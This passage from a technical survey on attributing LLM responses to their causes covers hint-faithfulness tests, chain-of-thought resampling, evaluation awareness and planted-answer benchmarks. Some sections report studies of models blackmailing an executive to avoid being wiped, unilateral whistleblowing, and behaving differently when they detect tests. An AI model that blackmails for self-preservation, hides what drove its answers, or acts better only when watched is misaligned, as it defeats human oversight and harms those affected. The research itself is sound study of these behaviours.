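A tester can also ask the model to explain an answer it has already given. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, then asked the model, "What were the reasons behind your choice?" Another model judged whether the explanation mentioned the hint and relied on it, and agreed with human raters about 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed. Each hint was tested on 1,000 cases for each of the two open models and 50 for each of the two commercial ones.

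| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion | 36.1 | 66.3 | 54 | 68 |
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 | 14.1 | 26 | 54 |
| Answer key in tags | 3.0 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 14.4 | 14 | 4 |

Most of the rates are very low, though all four models are now old. A more pointed question, which asked the models to list any outside hint separately, helped in some cases. It raised Llama's rate for unauthorised access to 48.3%, but lowered GPT-4o's rate for the expert's opinion from 54% to 42%.

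How often Llama's explanations credited the hint also depended on the hint's supposed source. Among cases where the hint had changed Llama's answer, the explanation credited a Stanford professor's suggestion 21.2% of the time and a taxi driver's 2.3% of the time. Llama may have left out the taxi driver because such a source makes a poor justification.

Alon and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by directing the model's attention. They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind RelP, to give each token of the question a relevance score R for the original answer. While the model wrote its explanation, they changed the attention weights in layers 17 to 19:

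new weight on token i = old weight + α × Rᵢ

They set α as high as they could before the text became repetitive. In Llama, this raised the rate for the expert's opinion from 36.1% to 47.7% and the rate for the answer key from 3.0% to 10.0%, so most explanations still failed. The tests covered only hints that had changed the answer, so they don't show whether the method would make a model credit a hint it had ignored, which a tester would also need to know before trusting the explanations.

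### When the reasoning contains a copy of the fact

Written reasoning also complicates the deletion test. Suppose a model reads the launch notes and writes, "The notes say that the launch has moved to Friday, so the answer is Friday." The fact appears in both the prompt and the reasoning. The table gives invented probabilities for the final answer.

| Launch sentence in the prompt | Reasoning | Probability of "Friday" |
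|---|---|---|
| Present | Original | 0.97 |
| Deleted | Original | 0.95 |
| Deleted | Written again from the edited prompt | 0.05 |

If the tester deletes the launch sentence but keeps the old reasoning, the effect is ln(0.97 / 0.95) = 0.02. If the model writes its reasoning again, the effect is ln(0.97 / 0.05) = 2.97. The first test measures only what the launch sentence adds once the model has copied it. The difference follows from how reasoning contributes to an answer:

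p(answer | context) = Σ over reasoning r of p(r | context) × p(answer | context, r)

Keeping the old reasoning fixes r, so the test measures only the change in the last factor. A fact that affects the answer mainly by changing the model's written reasoning will seem to have no effect.

Reasoning varies between runs, so to measure the full effect, the tester should have the model generate new reasoning from each prompt many times and compare how often each answer occurs. Scoring the saved reasoning as well as the answer takes fewer runs. Deleting the launch sentence should make the first "Friday" in the reasoning much less likely. The tester can then delete both the launch sentence and the reasoning sentence containing that "Friday" to see whether the answer depends on them.

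However, a fact can affect the reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one piece of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point.

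Macar and colleagues moved reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also made the model write "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. They describe the result as nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. The reasoning contained no copies of the hint to delete, so the only way to remove the hint's influence is to generate new reasoning from a prompt without it.

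They found something similar when they had Qwen3-8B assess job applicants' CVs that were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. Models' reasoning almost never contains any mention of such biases. But differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate comes from a regression on eight CV prompts and was statistically significant for only five of them, so it is weaker evidence than the hint experiment.

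### Resampling one sentence of the reasoning

The sentences of a model's reasoning can be tested in much the same way as sentences in a prompt. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence affected the final answer:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence being tested, then have the model write that sentence and everything after it again, 100 times.
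2. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
3. Compare the final answers in the remaining runs with those from 100 runs that keep the original sentence.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

importance = Σ over answers a of p′(a) × ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of runs ending in answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. If changing the sentence lowers the share of one answer from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the share of the only other answer from 0.1 to 0.7, the importance is 1.03. If the shares don't change, the importance is zero.

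Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by the same 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more on average than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 needs only three (110), so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially headed toward 20. The thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of runs ending in the right answer rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, missed the effect of this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the calculation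 that the sentence started.

The second test looks for direct links between sentences. It applies attention knockout to one sentence of the reasoning at a time, in every head and layer, and measures how the token probabilities in each later sentence change. In the binary problem, it found a link between the sentence where the model discovered that 20 and 19 disagreed and a much later one where the model returned to the disagreement.

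The links it found had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects, but it is too low for a tester to use one method in place of the other. They also acknowledge that the analysis doesn't fully deal with sentences that any one of several earlier steps could have produced on its own.

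### Whether a stated motive made a difference

Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They then compared the model's decisions with and without the idea.

They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning sometimes includes statements that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

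For each of four models, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, fewer rounds than any other type of statement required. Eliminating them changed the decisions by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in a two-way choice that starts at 50%. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects.

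This is good evidence that the statements themselves did little to cause the blackmail. It doesn't show that the planned shutdown had no effect, because the emails about it stayed in the prompt. Testing the shutdown's effect would require editing those emails and having the model reason again. Macar and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't settle whether models act to preserve themselves.

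*Why Did My Model Do That* describes an edit of this kind. Kimi K2.5 often blew the whistle after reading a file about surveillance. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane text, the whistleblowing rate fell from 65% to 0%.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Researchers can also test an idea's effect by inserting it into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model's reasoning on another run. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

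Handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had almost no effect, while sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a resampled one. Handwritten sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Part of the difference may come from the sentences' content, since two expressions of doubt can differ in strength. Still, a handwritten sentence's lack of effect is only weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter.

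### Scoring the prompt and the reasoning together

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of computation. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), keeps the original text and tests how each part of the prompt and reasoning affects the probability of each later part. It removes units, usually sentences, runs the model on what remains, and fits a linear formula for every unit t of the output:

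log-probability of t per token ≈ γ + Σ αₛ × (prompt unit s present) + Σ βᵤ × (earlier reasoning unit u present)

The result is a table of scores for every link from an earlier unit to a later one. A prompt and output with 100 units need about 100 runs, because each run gives the probabilities of all the later units at once.

Wei and colleagues call this a structural causal model, but by default they remove only one unit at a time. The formula for each output unit then has exactly as many unknowns as distinct measurements, so without the optional penalty on large weights, each score is the leave-one-out effect per token. Removing only the launch sentence, or only its copy in the reasoning, can therefore have little effect on the answer because the other remains. The launch sentence should still get a high score for its effect on the reasoning sentence that copied it, which is a reason to look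 at the whole table and not only the scores for the answer.

A second version also removes random pairs of units. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, and this version tests 100 of them, so it has only a 2% chance of removing the launch sentence and its copy together. This doubled the number of runs but improved the results only slightly.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores by removing the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and measuring the fall in log-probability. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; higher is better. The last column shows the better result from two attempts to have the model rank the units itself.

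| Model | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors, suppression | The model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 107.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 117.8 |
| DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 67.5 |

AttriCoT also came first in nearly all of the comparisons on four other datasets. The test favours it over Thought Anchors because both AttriCoT and the test measure falls in the log-probability of the original text, while Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. AttriCoT's lead over the models' own rankings is much larger and more informative. It suggests that these models are poor at identifying which earlier steps their text depended on.

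The scores also show that the prompt's influence relative to earlier reasoning was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and often rose again between the middle and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but they haven't yet tested this. If they are right, deleting an early copy of a fact from the reasoning may not be enough, because the model can read the original in the prompt again later.

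### Sentences that mention a test

Models sometimes write that a prompt may be a test. Many researchers worry that a model that notices it is being tested will behave better than it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite two studies with conflicting conclusions about whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its behaviour.

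Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) studied eight open-weight models on four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had none, and compared the effect with that of inserting other sentences about the model's own thinking. When a model remarked on being tested without any insertion, they resampled until no such remarks appeared. They also compared unedited runs with and without these remarks.

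The effects were mostly small as measured by Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Inserting a remark about the test a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and removing one had an effect of at most 0.12. Inserting a remark at the very start had a larger effect, making noncommittal answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points more common. The researchers think the models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

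Another possible explanation, based on Macar and colleagues' results, is that the models ignored the inserted sentences, which came from a small fixed set, because they were out of place. That can't explain the small effects of removal, where the model wrote all the new text itself. But removal often failed because the model kept mentioning the test, sometimes until the limit of 20 attempts. The averages also combine opposite changes. On political questions, an inserted remark moved GPT-OSS-120B towards left-leaning answers by 26.1 points, while other models became more noncommittal.

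The parallel study, by Aranguri and Bloom (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 refused more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, when its reasoning mentioned a test. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the study shows that newer open-weight models make such remarks more often, which makes them look safer than they are. The study's causal evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. Knecht and colleagues tested the same model on different benchmarks, so both results could be correct.

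The content of the remark may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind than with the second. Ten of eleven inserted sentences changed compliance in the expected direction. An average over both kinds could therefore be close to zero even if each kind had a real effect. But this evidence also comes only from Qwen3-32B, the model responsible for most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues found.

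Even removing every mention of a test from a model's reasoning wouldn't show that recognising the test had no effect on its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of Python annotation, more often in prompts that looked like tests. They then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The difference in behaviour between test-like and ordinary prompts was still 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

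Heidari and colleagues found only a weak relationship between what six models wrote about being tested and what a probe measured in their activations, with rank correlations below 0.19 across all models and layers. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness, which left little variation for the probe to match. The probe may also have picked up something other than test awareness, such as the format of the prompts.

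To learn whether signs of a test affected a response, a tester therefore needs to change those signs in the prompt and have the model write both its reasoning and its answer again.

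## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers usually judge an attribution method by deleting the text it ranks highest and measuring how much less likely the response becomes. A method that works by deletion has an advantage in this test. Planting a fact in the prompt gives a more independent check, because researchers know where the model's answer came from before they run any method.

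### Judging removals by more removals

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* shows this advantage clearly in a comparison of four methods on five datasets with three models. AttriBoT, which estimates leave-one-out effects, found the single source whose removal mattered most in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. ContextCite, which fits a formula to the effects of random removals, had the highest linear datamodeling score, which is also based on random removals, in all 15. TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the context, had the lowest score on that measure in all 15.

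TokenShapley may be a poor method. The removal tests can't show whether it is, because any method that measures something other than the effect of removal gets a low score on them.

Removal is the right test for someone who wants to know what deleting a sentence would do. It is circular, though, to treat a good score on that test as proof that the method found the text the model relied on. If two sentences both give the launch day, leave-one-out scores both near zero, because deleting either one leaves the day in the other. A test that deletes one sentence at a time gives the same result for the same reason, so it can't reveal the error.

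Other tests have similar problems. Some check whether a method's scores add up to the total change in the output, but methods designed to meet this condition pass trivially (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can be unfair when they remove different amounts of information for different methods. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that editing a prompt can make the model refuse.

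### Planting an answer

If a model normally names Warsaw as the capital of Poland but answers "London" after reading a passage that gives London as the capital, the passage must have caused the answer. A method that attributes the answer to other text is wrong, and the tester can know this without deleting any of the input.

Tests that plant information in the input still need a control. In one version of their citation experiment, Khan and Bhuyan took four words from one sentence of an answer and planted them in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer cited, so planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without this comparison, the first rates would look like strong evidence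 that planted words attract citations.

Planting a sentence's words raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 points when only citations for that sentence were counted, though just one of the four datasets had enough questions for a firm estimate.

### Planted answers for testing highlights

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used planted answers to test methods that highlight the most important words in a prompt. They first asked each model a question without context to find its memorised answer. For example, when asked where Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters, the model answered "Newport". They then added one or two passages, each containing a different, wrong answer.

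| Arrangement | Passages added | Answers they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One false passage about the club | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | One passage about a wrestling company | Santiago |
| Double conflicting | Two false passages about the club | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | The wrestling passage, then a false passage about the club | Santiago, Ankara |

The model's answer shows where it got the information. In the double conflicting arrangement, for example, the answer "Calgary" must come from the second passage. Sun and colleagues also reversed the order of the two passages to check whether position mattered.

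Answers from memory are harder to identify. The researchers tried to exclude passages that revealed the memorised answer, but the Ankara passage in their example describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales". A model that answers "Newport" after reading this passage may have taken the answer from it rather than from memory.

The questions came from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact use single false sentences, such as one giving Valletta as the capital of Afghanistan, with average lengths of 38 and 45. Fakepedia and ConflictQA use longer passages, with average lengths of 705 and 593. The paper gives no unit, but its examples fit characters much better than words, so even the longer passages are probably only a paragraph or two. The five models were GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

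Sun and colleagues compared three established methods with a new one of their own:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how far the raw score of the answer falls.
- Integrated gradients uses a prompt made of padding as its baseline and averages over ten points.
- Their attention method finds the head in the last layer that most favours the model's answer, and uses that head's attention weights.
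- MechLight also uses the attention weights of one head, but chooses the head from all layers and takes a rival answer into account.

### How MechLight works

MechLight scores every head with the formula that Yu and colleagues used to find context heads and memory heads. The formula measures how much a head directly favours one answer over another, in this case the model's answer over a rival. MechLight then highlights the words that the highest-scoring head attends to most. If the launch notes also contained an old line giving Thursday, MechLight would find the head that most favours "Friday" over "Thursday" and highlight the words with the largest attention weights in that head.

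MechLight borrows one result from mechanistic research and is far from a full analysis of the mechanism. It looks at a single head and never intervenes on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes a later version of the study. Sun acknowledges there that later layers may cancel what the head adds, and that attention weights don't guarantee that information moved. Disabling each head in turn would give better causal evidence but take much longer.

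Unlike the other methods, MechLight also requires the rival answer. For questions where memory and context disagree, it chooses an attention head based on which of the two answers the model gave. That choice may explain part of its success at distinguishing these cases.

### How well the highlights matched the known source

Sun and colleagues used three kinds of measure. For prompts with two passages, the rank margin is

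margin = average rank of tokens from the unused passage − average rank of tokens from the used passage

where rank 1 is the most important. A positive margin means that the method ranked the right passage higher. For a single passage, they compared its ranks in prompts where the model answered from memory with those in prompts where it answered from the passage.

The next measure shows how much the five highest scores in the context reveal about the source:

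share of uncertainty removed = [H(source) − H(source | scores)] / H(source)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If half of the answers come from the context and half from memory, H(source) is one bit. If the scores remove 20% of that uncertainty, 0.8 bits remain, so the scores are still a poor guide to which source an answer came from.

The third measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the rank of the answer word, averaged across prompts. If that word ranks first in one prompt and fourth in another, the result is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. The table gives medians or averages across models and datasets.

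| Measure | MechLight | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed: context or memory, one conflicting passage | 16.5% | 19.8% | About 9% | About 9% |
| Uncertainty removed: first or second passage | 24.9% | 17.9% | Lower | Lower |
| Mean reciprocal rank, one conflicting passage | 0.345 | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 |
| Mean reciprocal rank, two passages | 0.526 | Highly variable | 0.436 | 0.162 |

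MechLight did best overall. Feature ablation was slightly better at distinguishing context from memory when the two conflicted, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. All four methods did better when the context was irrelevant, and in that case MechLight outperformed feature ablation.

Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients has little value for understanding how a model uses context. This is fair for identifying the source, but the method found the answer word almost as well as MechLight did. Its poor results may be partly due to averaging over ten points, which is probably too few for an accurate estimate.

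Even MechLight's results are modest in absolute terms. Its highlights removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty about which of two passages the model had used. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.345 could mean that the answer word ranked about third in every prompt, or that it ranked first in about a third of prompts and far down the list in the rest.

### Longer passages and misleading positions

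All four methods got worse with longer contexts. On ConflictQA, they all had difficulty ranking the answer word even among the ten most important tokens. These passages are probably short, so the methods may do much worse on real documents.

With two longer passages, each method also favoured one position. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, next to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The bias was strong enough to make some margins negative. For example, when the answer came from the second passage, MechLight often ranked the first one higher. The pattern remained after the researchers swapped the passages, so the content of the passages wasn't the cause. A tester can run the same check by reversing the documents in a prompt. If the answer stays the same but the highlights move to whichever document comes first, the highlights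 reflect position.

Sun examined 50 failures from each of the four datasets. In each failure, the model copied the planted answer, but none of the five highlighted tokens matched it. With short contexts, the highlights often fell on punctuation or opening words such as "The" and "Fact:". With longer contexts, they often fell on descriptions or names next to the answer. Highlights on question words such as "Who" occurred in all four datasets. A highlight next to the answer would still point to the right sentence, so this measure is stricter than many testers need.

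Removal tests would have led to a different choice of method. Sun and colleagues ran them on two models and two datasets, with one and with two conflicting passages, which gave eight comparisons. Removing the tokens ranked highest by MechLight did not cause the largest drop in any of them. Attention was the worst method for finding the answer word, but removing its highest-ranked tokens caused the largest drop in three of the four comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B. When Sun and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens, however, MechLight did best in four of the eight comparisons.

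The planted tests favor a method based on attention heads that copy words, because the answer is always a short phrase that the model can copy from one passage. If the model had to work out the launch day from two notes, the word "Friday" might not appear in the prompt, and the right highlights would cover both notes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover answers that combine several passages.

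### Passages that the model has already learned

A planted falsehood contradicts the model's memory, so it shows whether an answer came from the context or from memory. In ordinary use, the two often agree. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* creates this agreement by training models on some documents and then putting passages from them in the prompt.

The study's test set, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three come from documents used to fine-tune the models, and three from documents that the researchers held back. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and rewrote the chosen ones as a continuous text. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions given without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B, and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

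The models clearly learned something relevant, but not necessarily from the passages. According to the paper, the questions and answers came from the training data, so the models may have memorised answers directly. The held-back passages may not have been new to them either, since the original models already answered about half of the questions without any context.

Besides ContextCite, AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the researchers tested TracLLM, which repeatedly halves the context and keeps the most promising parts. It scores a passage both by removing it and by presenting it alone. The measures count correct answers instead of using the probability of a saved response. With A for accuracy, they are

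sufficiency = [A(top passages only) − A(no context)] / [A(full context) − A(no context)]

necessity = [A(full context) − A(top passages removed)] / [A(full context) − A(no context)]

The researchers calculate sufficiency and necessity on the model before fine-tuning and combine them as √(sufficiency × necessity). For example, TracLLM's top passage had a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.75 on Llama 3 8B, which gives √0.375 = 0.61. Stability measures how similar each method's rankings of the passages are before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top of the list, and is 1 if the rankings are identical. The table shows the combined score for the top passage and the stability of the ranking.

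| Method | Combined, Llama 3 8B | Combined, Qwen3 8B | Combined, Qwen3 32B | Stability, Llama 3 8B | Stability, Qwen3 8B | Stability, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

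TracLLM had the highest combined score for the top passage on all three models, and in seven of nine comparisons when the top two and top three passages were included. But the test is again partly circular, because it removes passages and presents them alone, which is how TracLLM scores them. Counting correct answers is still an improvement, because a change of wording no longer affects the result.

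The scores also look imprecise. All 18 sufficiency and necessity scores for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM on Llama 3 8B are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This suggests that the full context improved accuracy only a little, so a few questions could change a score considerably.

Stability ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the model's knowledge strongly affected which passages ranked first. Scores from the three methods that use the response's probability fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

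Finally, the researchers converted each method's scores into labels. A high score meant that a passage contributed through the context, and a low score meant that the model already knew its content. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% by chance. The methods weren't designed to produce such labels, which may partly explain the poor result. Also, the reference labels record which documents the researchers used for fine-tuning, not which source produced a given answer. Brink and colleagues' activation probes did much better on a related task, but they had been trained for it on labelled examples.

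### What a near-zero score means

The study counts low stability as a failure, on the grounds that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score after the model learns the same information. But the score should fall under the counterfactual definition of use. If a fine-tuned model's probability of giving the right answer is 0.95 with the passage and 0.94 without it, the leave-one-out effect is ln(0.95 / 0.94) ≈ 0.01, which is correct because the passage made almost no difference. A perfect leave-one-out method could therefore have low stability.

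The researchers distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains. In one of their examples, a passage states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. A model that already knows this may give the same answer without the passage, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

They are right that a system discarding low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. That is a reason to test separately whether a passage supports the answer, by comparing the two, but it doesn't make the low score wrong. A method that also credited passages the model didn't need would mislead an investigator trying to find which text triggered an unwanted response.

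A near-zero score also doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage, because either the passage or the model's memory alone may have been enough to produce the answer, as in Abbas and colleagues' tests. So a low score is evidence that the answer didn't depend on the passage, but not that the model recalled the answer instead of reading it.

### When irrelevant text suppresses memory

A model can also fail to give an answer it knows because the context is about something else. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* until someone adds a passage about medieval poetry. Citing earlier work, the paper says that models fail to give answers they know in over 60% of cases, whether or not the context is relevant.

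That is broader than the original finding. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure of over 60% as an example from scientific knowledge. The paper found that models recalled their own knowledge better when given irrelevant documents than when given documents that were contradictory or supplied only part of the answer.

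Irrelevant documents still had a large effect. Cheng and colleagues tested each model on facts it had already recalled correctly, added one to four irrelevant documents, and offered "unknown" as an answer option. The table shows how often four of the six models chose "unknown" on ConflictQA.

| Model | Told to combine the documents with its own knowledge | Told that the documents are insufficient | Told to write out its own knowledge first |
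|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

The models hadn't lost the knowledge, since changing the instruction largely restored it. They seem to have treated the question as being about the documents, even though the first instruction also asked them to use what they knew.

Newer models appear less susceptible. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models that searched documents repeatedly gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. These searches also returned relevant documents, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' results.

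*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on 125 questions, with and without lists of facts from Wikidata. The average F1 score was 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with facts about an unrelated question, though GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the unrelated facts. The instructions also differed between these two conditions, which may explain some or all of the gap.

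### The problem with an empty prompt as the baseline

Many tests compare the full context with no context at all. If irrelevant text suppresses memory, this comparison mixes two effects, because emptying the prompt removes the relevant fact but may also make it easier for the model to recall the answer. Suppose a model knows an answer, and its prompt contains one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage. These probabilities are invented:

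| Context | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both passages | 0.95 |
| Relevant passage only | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant passage only | 0.45 |
| None | 0.90 |

Deleting the whole context has an effect of only ln(0.95 / 0.90) = 0.05, which suggests that the context hardly mattered. Deleting only the relevant passage has an effect of ln(0.95 / 0.45) = 0.75, but the model needed that passage only because the irrelevant one was there.

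Removing the whole context can thus leave the response unchanged even when removing one passage would change it, so a tester who starts by emptying the prompt should also remove passages individually. Shapley values show both effects here, with 0.40 for the relevant passage and −0.35 for the irrelevant one, but their total of 0.05 is misleading.

A correct answer to an empty prompt shows that the model can recall the fact under those conditions, but not that it would have recalled it among unrelated documents or that it did so in the original response. A better way to find out whether one fact in a document mattered is to remove that fact from the document and compare the responses.

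Instructions can distort the comparison even more than irrelevant text. When Canedo supplied no facts but told the models to use only the facts provided, the average score was 0.035, compared with 0.299 when the models were free to use their own knowledge. In an early version of the experiment, Canedo gave the restrictive instruction only when facts were present, and the facts seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on questions that required three reasoning steps and by 0.338 on those that required four. Canedo retracted this result after using the same instruction in both conditions. Scores were then higher with the facts, by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively, although the second gain was statistically inconclusive.

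Jeripity Venkata found a similar effect with false documents. When told to use only the document, five models followed it essentially every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge, with the same document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. A tester who removes the launch notes should therefore keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the notes, the model may answer "I don't know" without them just because it is following that instruction.

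## Explaining behaviour found in ordinary conversations

When researchers plant a hint or a false fact in a prompt, they know in advance what to look for, but these tests cover a narrow range of causes. In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows which part of the prompt led to an odd response, and the cause may be something no researcher would think to plant. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system of AI agents that finds unexpected responses to real users' prompts and looks for their causes by editing the prompts.

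### From an odd response to its cause

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts and collect 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
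3. Have an agent try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collect new responses to each version, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weaker investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returned

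floor(random × max) + min

where random is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The agent also tried other edits:

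| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The rest of the script is gone | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs | 43% |

Changing one name lowers the error rate by 70 or 80 percentage points, and changing both lowers it by 84. The separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect, as happens when pieces of information work together. Gemma evidently made the mistake mainly when both names suggested the limits of a range.

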